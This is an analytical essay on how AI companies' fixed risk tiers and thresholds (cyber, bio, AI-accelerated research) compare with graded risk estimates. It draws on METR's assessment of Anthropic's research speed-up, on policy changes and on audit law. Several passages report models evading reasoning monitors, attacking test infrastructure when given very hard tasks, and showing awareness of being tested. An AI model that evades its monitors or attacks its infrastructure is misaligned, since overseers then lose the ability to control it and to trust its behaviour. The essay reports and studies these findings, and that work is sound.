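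Models in the same tier can also differ. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both Critical. OpenAI also described them as the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity. It found that they were worse at resisting attempts to bypass their restrictions, so it changed when they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Each of these changes could affect the risk, but all three models are in the same tier.

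Success rates in the UK institute's simulation no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, though the time and cost of each attack might. Comparing the two will require more testing.

The High tier is also broad. The next table compares two models in it with GPT-6 Astra, using figures from Astra's system card.

| Cybersecurity test | GPT-6 Luna (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
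|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacks using known flaws | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
| The same, with flaws disclosed in June–August 2026 | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in browser components | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking through software barriers | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

On SEC-Bench Pro, GPT-6 Sol is closer to Astra than to Luna, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, also rated High, is closer still at 79.1%. Someone judging by this test alone might group both Sols with Astra. The harder tests suggest the grouping OpenAI chose, because only Astra often succeeds on them. The tier therefore shows a real jump in the ability to carry out hard attacks, but it hides large differences in easier work that could still help criminals.

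It is harder to tell whether this loss affects OpenAI's own choices. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that it had adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, although all three were rated High. It applied the same safeguards to GPT-6 Sol and Luna as to their predecessors. If OpenAI really does choose safeguards based on each model's capabilities, the loss has little effect on those choices.

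### When the risk changes and the tier does not

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a gap in the ASL-3 safeguards it had introduced with Claude Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap opened in the month Anthropic announced the safeguards, and the company did not notice it for most of a year.

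The models' capability tiers did not change because their abilities had not changed. The risk was higher than Anthropic had believed, but how much higher depends on who the contractors were and what they asked for. Suppose, for illustration, that the filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and contractors account for 1% of traffic. If contractors are as likely as anyone else to make dangerous requests, leaving them unfiltered lets 19% more dangerous requests through. If they are a tenth as likely, the increase is about 2%.

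According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the disclosure led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons, although not above "low". A verbal rating of overall risk could therefore reflect a change that the capability tier could not. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot that it did not have to.

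A more precise risk estimate would not have closed the gap in filter coverage any sooner, because anyone calculating the risk in 2025 would have assumed the filters were running and got a precise answer that was too low. Anthropic needed to check which conversations its filters covered. Once it had found the gap, an estimate would have helped outsiders judge how serious it was, which they cannot do from the number of conversations alone.

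GPT-5.6 Sol likewise remained High after the Hugging Face incident. The incident was evidence of how the model behaves with its safeguards off, while OpenAI's tiers mainly describe what a model can do. OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have prevented the breach, so the incident may have had little bearing on the risk from use by ordinary customers. It had much more bearing on the risk from OpenAI's internal testing.

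OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, in which a model faces very hard tasks and could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Awareness of being tested may partly explain Astra's better behavior. In a separate simulation of everyday coding work, its reasoning showed such awareness in 8.8% of tasks, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the difference in behavior is real, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, was more likely to attack without being asked than Astra, rated Critical, though Astra could do more damage if it did. An engineer deciding which model to run with fewer restrictions would need to estimate both the likelihood of an attack and the damage, and the tier helps only with the damage.

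## What happened at the threshold for AI-accelerated research?

The biology and cybersecurity thresholds describe abilities in words, so nobody can compare a company's yes-or-no judgment with a measurement of exactly the same thing. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closer to allowing that comparison. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's AI to improve twice as fast as before, and in 2026 METR used the company's internal data to estimate the rate of improvement.

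### What counts as doubling

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace its whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost. To meet the doubling criterion, Anthropic must observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

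Because gains in AI multiply, doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In the policy's example, a developer normally gains a factor of three each year from more computing power and another factor of three from more efficient algorithms, or ninefold in total. At double the rate, it would make two years of gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

Researchers would have to speed up even more. If computing power still grows threefold a year, because it depends on chips and money, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In this model, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour if computing power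 for experiments grows as usual. Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times as much labour at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because researchers would use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up about twelve times.

Under the same model, measures of output are a poor guide to the threshold. Doubling researchers' labour would speed up progress in the policy's example by only about 21%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Even if this amounted to eight times as much useful research labour, which is doubtful, overall progress would be only about 1.9 times as fast.

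### From February to November 2026

Anthropic concluded in its first Risk Report, in February, that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before it could replace researchers.

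METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The rating was probably right, but readers could not have confirmed that from the report.

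In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that the threshold had not been met. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic wrote that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code going into the company's production systems, and that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was also less sure than before that the threshold had not been met, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

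The one-word rating reflected little of this. METR summarised February's conclusion as "very low", while ai.rud.is describes the rating as staying at "low", so it moved by at most one step in the six months when Anthropic's best tests stopped working.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, from mid-August to late October, and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by July.

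The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the speed-up itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

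Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and described the threshold in its prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions. On 2 November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

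| Date in 2026 | Source | Had Anthropic met the threshold? | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report, public version | No | Less than 2 |
| 14 August | Risk Report, private version | No, but plausibly above 2 | Just under 2 |
| 2 November | Prospectus | Perhaps imminently | None given |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly, as early as July | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not with this model, though "uncertain" | None given in the finding |
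| 10 November | Prospectus | Yes, based on expectations | None given |

Between August and November, the official answer changed from no to yes, while the central estimates stayed close to 2. The estimates came from different evidence, so they can't show that the true rate stayed the same. But they give little support for a sudden jump, which someone who saw only the answers might have inferred.

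### Why the answer depends on the wording

The estimate is so close to the threshold that small choices about how to apply the rule can determine whether it was crossed. If plausible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the index's confidence interval implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. If METR's overall judgement of "about twice" is its median estimate, the chance is about 50%.

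The choice of baseline matters most. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. Progress is 1.9 times as fast, which falls short of a threshold set at doubling. If the true earlier rate was 9.5 points, progress has exactly doubled and the threshold is met, so a 5% error in measuring the earlier rate is enough to change the result.

Anthropic also has to decide which past rate to use. Its rule refers to the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to a speed-up in late 2025, and Anthropic was fairly confident that such factors explained that year's acceleration. If progress had continued at 13 points a year for three generations of models without significant help from AI, that rate would become the baseline, and 19 points a year would be only 1.5 times as fast.

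When METR included models from all developers in the index analysis, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because either the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Comparing the pace of research with its past pace also differs from comparing it with the pace without AI. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, but AI kept it steady, AI has doubled the rate without any visible acceleration. Anthropic reworded the rule in July to make clear that this would not meet the threshold, reasoning that such a trend might continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. The August statement that research was "not yet" twice as fast used research without AI as the baseline, while METR's index figure compares two periods.

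The word "expect" is even more open to interpretation. The policy gives no date by which the doubling must arrive and no probability at which it counts as expected. Someone who was sure the speed-up had not reached 2, but thought it was 1.9 and rising, could reasonably say they expected the doubling. The system card of 9 November and the prospectus of 10 November can therefore both be right, since the card concerns a released model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

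Published estimates had also been rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces them from at least 1.5 in an Anthropic system card in late September to about 1.7 in a later card and 1.9 in METR's report. Part of the increase to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, not from faster progress.

It is reasonable to let expectations count because benchmarks show how fast a company was improving when it built the models it is testing, and by then it has already moved on to the next ones. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. If it waited until a doubling was clear in the scores, it could put safeguards in place too late.

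The third source of doubt is how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it. At that share, if progress were twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. A rule that required AI alone to double the rate would therefore be met only when overall progress was 2.25 times as fast. Anthropic's rule is easier to satisfy because it requires only that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

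Any of these choices could change a yes to a no, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes 1.4, 1.8 and 2.25. An expert who preferred another baseline might move the central estimate a little without disputing the range. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's researchers mostly thought it had not done so by July. Their yes-or-no answers differ much more than their estimates do, and they also concern different months.

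### What the August answer left out

The difference between 1.97 and 2 should hardly have affected Anthropic's own plans. As in the earlier example of the two safeguards, a mistake very close to a well-placed threshold does little harm. The company also had the detailed evidence, so it could start preparing before it changed its official answer.

Outsiders had less information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the public August report with the private one that METR saw. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and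 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A public reader could not tell a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 1.3. In the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.3 would raise the usual ninefold annual gain to 17-fold, and a speed-up of 1.97 would raise it to 76-fold. A government deciding how soon it needs new laws, or a rival lab deciding how much to spend on security, might respond very differently to each.

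Some well-informed people had assumed something near the lower figure. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Cotra called the November report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Readers might have learned part of that news in August if Anthropic had published its central estimate. METR printed the 1.97 figure in November even though Anthropic could have redacted it, so the number was evidently not too sensitive to share by then.

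This is the clearest case so far of outsiders getting a yes-or-no answer without other information they could have used. The harm came from how little Anthropic published besides the answer, and the company could have published more without changing the rule.

The "yes" in November similarly doesn't show how far the speed-up exceeds the threshold. In the policy's example, progress at twice the usual rate means an 81-fold gain in a year, and progress at three times the rate means a 729-fold gain. Both meet the threshold, and Anthropic has no higher one for AI research, so the official answer will stay "yes" if the speed-up grows from 2 to 3.

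METR's range is also very wide, since speed-ups from 1.3 to 3 correspond to annual gains from 17-fold to 729-fold. A company can't use it to work out precisely how much time it has. Still, the range makes it look unlikely that nothing has changed or that progress is already five times as fast. Neither a bare "no" in August nor a bare "yes" in November would have counted against both possibilities.

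### What the threshold achieved

Because Anthropic had defined a threshold in advance, it eventually had to decide whether it had met it. A company that reported only a range could keep collecting data without ever deciding that anything had changed. Anthropic had said in its prospectus that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November it removed that sentence and announced that it had met the threshold. Investors, journalists and critics could then ask what the company would do about it.

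But the announcement was easy to miss. Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. It did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

The policy already included some consequences, such as the security research and logging listed earlier. Anthropic also plans to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all its bug-bounty participants combined. These plans would be useful at a speed-up of 1.8 as well as at 2, and the company could start most of them early. Anthropic suggests in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible.

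Other consequences depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors near that level can already make such arguments, it promises to match their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if needed. The rule on outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports also applies only to highly capable models.

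But the November decision was about the company's rate of progress, and Anthropic had written the day before that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not appear to meet the threshold, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. The promise to delay can also apply before such a model exists, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead. Even a firm public "yes" therefore did not make clear which commitments had come into force.

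Outsiders could not easily check the estimate either. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the redactions included forecasts for future models, which matter most for a decision based on expectations. Cotra adds that the public version also omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz complains that it omits METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

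That trust has some basis. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Full publication might have narrowed the disagreement among experts, or only made it public.

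METR published its range, the results of alternative analyses and its doubts about each. Readers could see that the choice of method moved the index estimate from 1.1 to 2.9, even though they could not repeat most of the work. They had no comparable information about how close Anthropic's 10 November decision had been.

### The same speed-up at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The same speed-up would lead to a different result under OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Unless research is fully automated, reaching that threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, so OpenAI would be well below it at two or even three times the 2024 pace.

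One objection is that this condition detects acceleration late. If "several months" means three, a company could make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before meeting the condition. By then, the models doing the research might be much more capable than the ones it designed its safeguards for. OpenAI labels the condition a lagging indicator and includes full automation as a leading one. But research could speed up a great deal before full automation, as METR pointed out about Anthropic's February report.

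A high threshold suits a drastic response. OpenAI's Critical tier calls for a halt in development, while Anthropic's plans at its threshold mostly let development continue. A company should want stronger evidence before halting development than before improving its logs. But a high threshold also leaves a wide gap between High and Critical. Doubling and quadrupling the pace of research could both fall in that gap, so the tier would not show which had happened.

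Google DeepMind's Critical threshold for accelerating research has no numerical cutoff. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

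The contrast with Anthropic may be real, since the two companies could be using AI differently or have reached different stages. But each company measured progress with its own index. METR's estimate for Anthropic also fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, which shows how much the choice of models can affect the result.

A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind's AI work, appeared to give a different account. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This could be consistent with the October finding. AI could be contributing a lot while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall trend steady, or the pace could have picked up after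 the company collected its data. Estimates of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it would help outsiders tell these explanations apart, provided the baseline is stated.

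## Do fixed tiers make commitments clearer and easier to audit?

Anthropic had to answer yes or no about its research threshold because it had written the threshold down in advance. Defenders of tiers can argue that this pressure is worth losing some detail. A category fixed in advance may be harder to dismiss than a probability that executives weigh afterwards, and it may give outsiders something definite to check. When a company has reasons to play down a risk, a broad category may also be easier to believe than a precise figure.

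### Deciding before the results come in

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow contrasts a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what it prohibits, and the second is a standard, because a court decides that afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but drivers can easily learn what they allow and courts can apply them easily. Kaplow therefore favours rules for situations that come up often and standards for rare and varied ones, since lawmakers would otherwise spend effort deciding cases that never arise.

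Kaplow separates the question of whether a law's content is decided in advance from the question of how detailed the law is. A rule could set a different speed limit for every bend and every kind of weather, and a standard could be very crude. An AI policy that said "We will restrict access if our experts' median estimate of the annual risk exceeds 0.5%" would be a rule based on a graded estimate. OpenAI's High tier in biology, by contrast, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and the company can decide what is meaningful after seeing the results. A company can get the benefit of deciding early by fixing a number in advance, just as it can by fixing a tier.

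Kaplow's case for rules applies only partly to AI companies because, unlike a driver subject to a speed limit, a company writes its own rule, applies it and can amend it. The argument that applies best is that people can plan around a rule they know in advance.

Planning is central to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the companies' policies. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay development or release if necessary. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop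 determined users from getting that advice, and store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

Karnofsky expects several benefits from tripwires. People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can support the same commitment, because those who think it is far off expect the company to do little more than run tests. Test designers get a clear target. A company that expects to reach the tripwire in a few years can hire and budget for the safeguards now. Since most tests are easier than the real task, the company can also leave a buffer by acting when a model gets close to the tripwire.

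None of this requires the tripwire to be coarse. Estimating how close a model is to the tripwire would help with planning at least as much as knowing that the model hasn't reached it. The "substantial chance" of success in Karnofsky's example is also a matter of degree. His ideal experiment would give novices the model, count how many succeed and compare them with a control group. Someone would still have to choose the success rate that counts as reaching the tripwire.

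Some evidence suggests that fixed commitments change what companies do. In a February 2026 review, Anthropic described its policy as "an internal forcing function", meaning that staff had to treat certain safeguards as requirements for launching a model. It credited the policy with the filters it developed to meet its ASL-3 standard, and noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy. But it did turn the filters on when the policy called for them, although it was unsure that the model needed them.

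According to Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this mechanism required only that a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own published standard, not that the commitments be "ironclad". If so, the strength of a tier depends on whether people notice when a company falls short or changes the standard.

### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It also publishes a changelog that gives its reasons for the changes, which makes it the easiest company to study. The table lists the changes that most affect its thresholds and promises.

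| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and survive autonomously now prompts more testing and preparation, but no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards | At the level first described, this ability did not call for ASL-3 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic drops its promise to define the next level's tests by the time it develops models at the current level | Thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" |
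| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal the weights, and the main threats did not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the implied promise to pause, and replaces two AI research thresholds with one | One company acting alone cannot keep overall risk low |
| April 2026 | The research threshold now clearly refers to the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
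| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the threshold for novel weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress no longer counts towards the research threshold, even if AI is responsible for much of it | The threshold should catch the start of rapid self-improvement |

The May 2025 change is the hardest to see from the tiers. The security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. On its policy page, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote.

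Anthropic's reasoning may be correct. The weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unfiltered model, and a widely shared trick for bypassing the filters could cause that more easily than a theft could. But the standard kept its name while covering fewer attackers, so comparing only the labels would not have revealed the change. People could spot it because Anthropic published both texts and recorded what it had altered, and a company could do that just as well for a numerical limit.

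The February 2026 change was much more visible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language, and critics noticed immediately. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many of its commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

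Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were also worried at first because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably, partly because they preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The original 2023 version had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened the exception.

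Many people had understood the promise as firmer than that. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one person recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. The comments also include the objection that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that his hopes for it had depended on governments turning it into regulation.

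The clear promise therefore gave critics a specific sentence to hold Anthropic to, which a promise only to weigh the risks carefully would not have done. It also led some people to rely on a commitment that was weaker than it looked.

Changes to thresholds can matter as much as changes to promises. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only one based on doubling the pace of progress, previously the test for the higher threshold. Under the old policy, crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from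 misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on sabotage risks for Opus 4.6, so it had already done some of what that requirement was meant to achieve. But Opus 4.6, which had been close to a threshold, was now further from one because the policy had changed, not the model.

Careful readers may also disagree about whether a change makes a policy stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set its threshold for novel weapons at significant help for teams seeking to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current version covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to meet. However, a model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists throughout the design and use of the weapon, which may make it harder to meet.

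A numerical limit would be easier to compare. If a company raised its limit on annual risk from 1% to 2%, everyone would recognise the change as a weakening. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give this as a reason for companies to set explicit limits on the risk they will accept. A company could still loosen its limit indirectly by switching to a method that gives lower risk estimates, so outsiders would need to watch the method too.

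The numbers in Anthropic's first policy made some failures easy to identify. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Readers could recognize both shortfalls without having to interpret a word like "significant". These requirements were among the most checkable parts of the policy, and among the first that Anthropic loosened. It extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise one.

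Other companies' changes can be harder to follow. Stelling and colleagues report that a draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests after its release in July 2025. The final policy, published in August, omitted those thresholds. Anthropic, by contrast, had not reworded its research threshold three weeks after announcing that it had met the threshold, and its policy page still listed the July version as current on 2 December 2026.

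### What an outsider can check

An auditor of a tier and an auditor of a numerical risk estimate have different questions to ask.

| Stage | If the company reports a tier | If the company reports a number |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Did the company fix the definition, and has it changed since? | Did the company fix the method, and has it changed since? |
| When the company decides | Did it test the model properly, and do the results fit the tier? | Do the inputs have good support, and do other experts get a similar answer? |
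| Afterwards | Are the required safeguards in place and working? | Do the forecasts match what happens over time? |

Tiers have an advantage in the last row. For example, Anthropic's ASL-3 filters left out contractors' conversations for most of a year. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have found this gap by checking which conversations went through the filters, without estimating the probability of a biological attack.

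The forecasts in the last row are much harder to check when they concern catastrophes. If the annual risk is 0.2%, an auditor would expect to wait 500 years for one event. But outsiders can test some other numbers within weeks. Suppose a company promises that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its filters will succeed, and an auditor makes 299 independent attempts of the kinds that real attackers use. If the true success rate were 1% or more, there would be less than a 5% chance of all 299 failing. The auditor would have to repeat the test because real attackers would keep adapting. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set such a limit.

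The wording of a tier matters most in the middle row. An auditor can confirm a test score, but can't confirm that a model gives "meaningful" help unless the company has defined the word. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored twelve company policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received one of seven scores between 0% and 100%, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases like "we may consider". One of two researchers first scored each criterion, and two more reviewed all the results. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas.

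| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of the 12 | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. The last column scores an imaginary company that copied the best available practice on each criterion. Even that company would get only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes capability thresholds.

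Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for describing their thresholds in words, partly because they had several tiers that called for different responses, but each got only 50%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for setting quantitative thresholds, and none stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to establish whether it has kept them.

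This counts against the argument that tiers, as companies currently write them, are easy to audit. It doesn't show that numbers would do better, because no company had based its policy on them. The ratings also cover only the documents, so a company with good practices and a brief policy would score badly, and breaking promises wouldn't lower a company's score. For example, xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

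The ranking also depends on what the raters choose to count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it does not reflect the loss of the pause commitment or the introduction of Risk Reports.

### What the law requires

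Until recently, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. Several governments now require such policies, and some can fine companies for breaking them.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The safety and security chapter of the Code (2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may do so in words.

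California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their capability thresholds, which may have several tiers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

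New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

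These laws increase the penalties for breaking a commitment but mostly let companies choose what to commit to, which gives them a reason to be vague. A court can easily tell whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours, but would struggle to decide whether a model could "significantly help" someone build a weapon. Unlike the rule-makers in Kaplow's examples, the company here both writes the rule and pays the fines, and a more precise threshold makes a violation easier to prove.

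A company can also keep its legal commitments separate from its more ambitious ones. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties. Regulators may therefore enforce that document rather than the policy with the thresholds discussed above.

### Why a broad tier can be easier to believe

When outsiders can't check a company's assessment, they have to consider what the company wants them to believe. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much someone with private information can credibly tell a person whose interests differ slightly.

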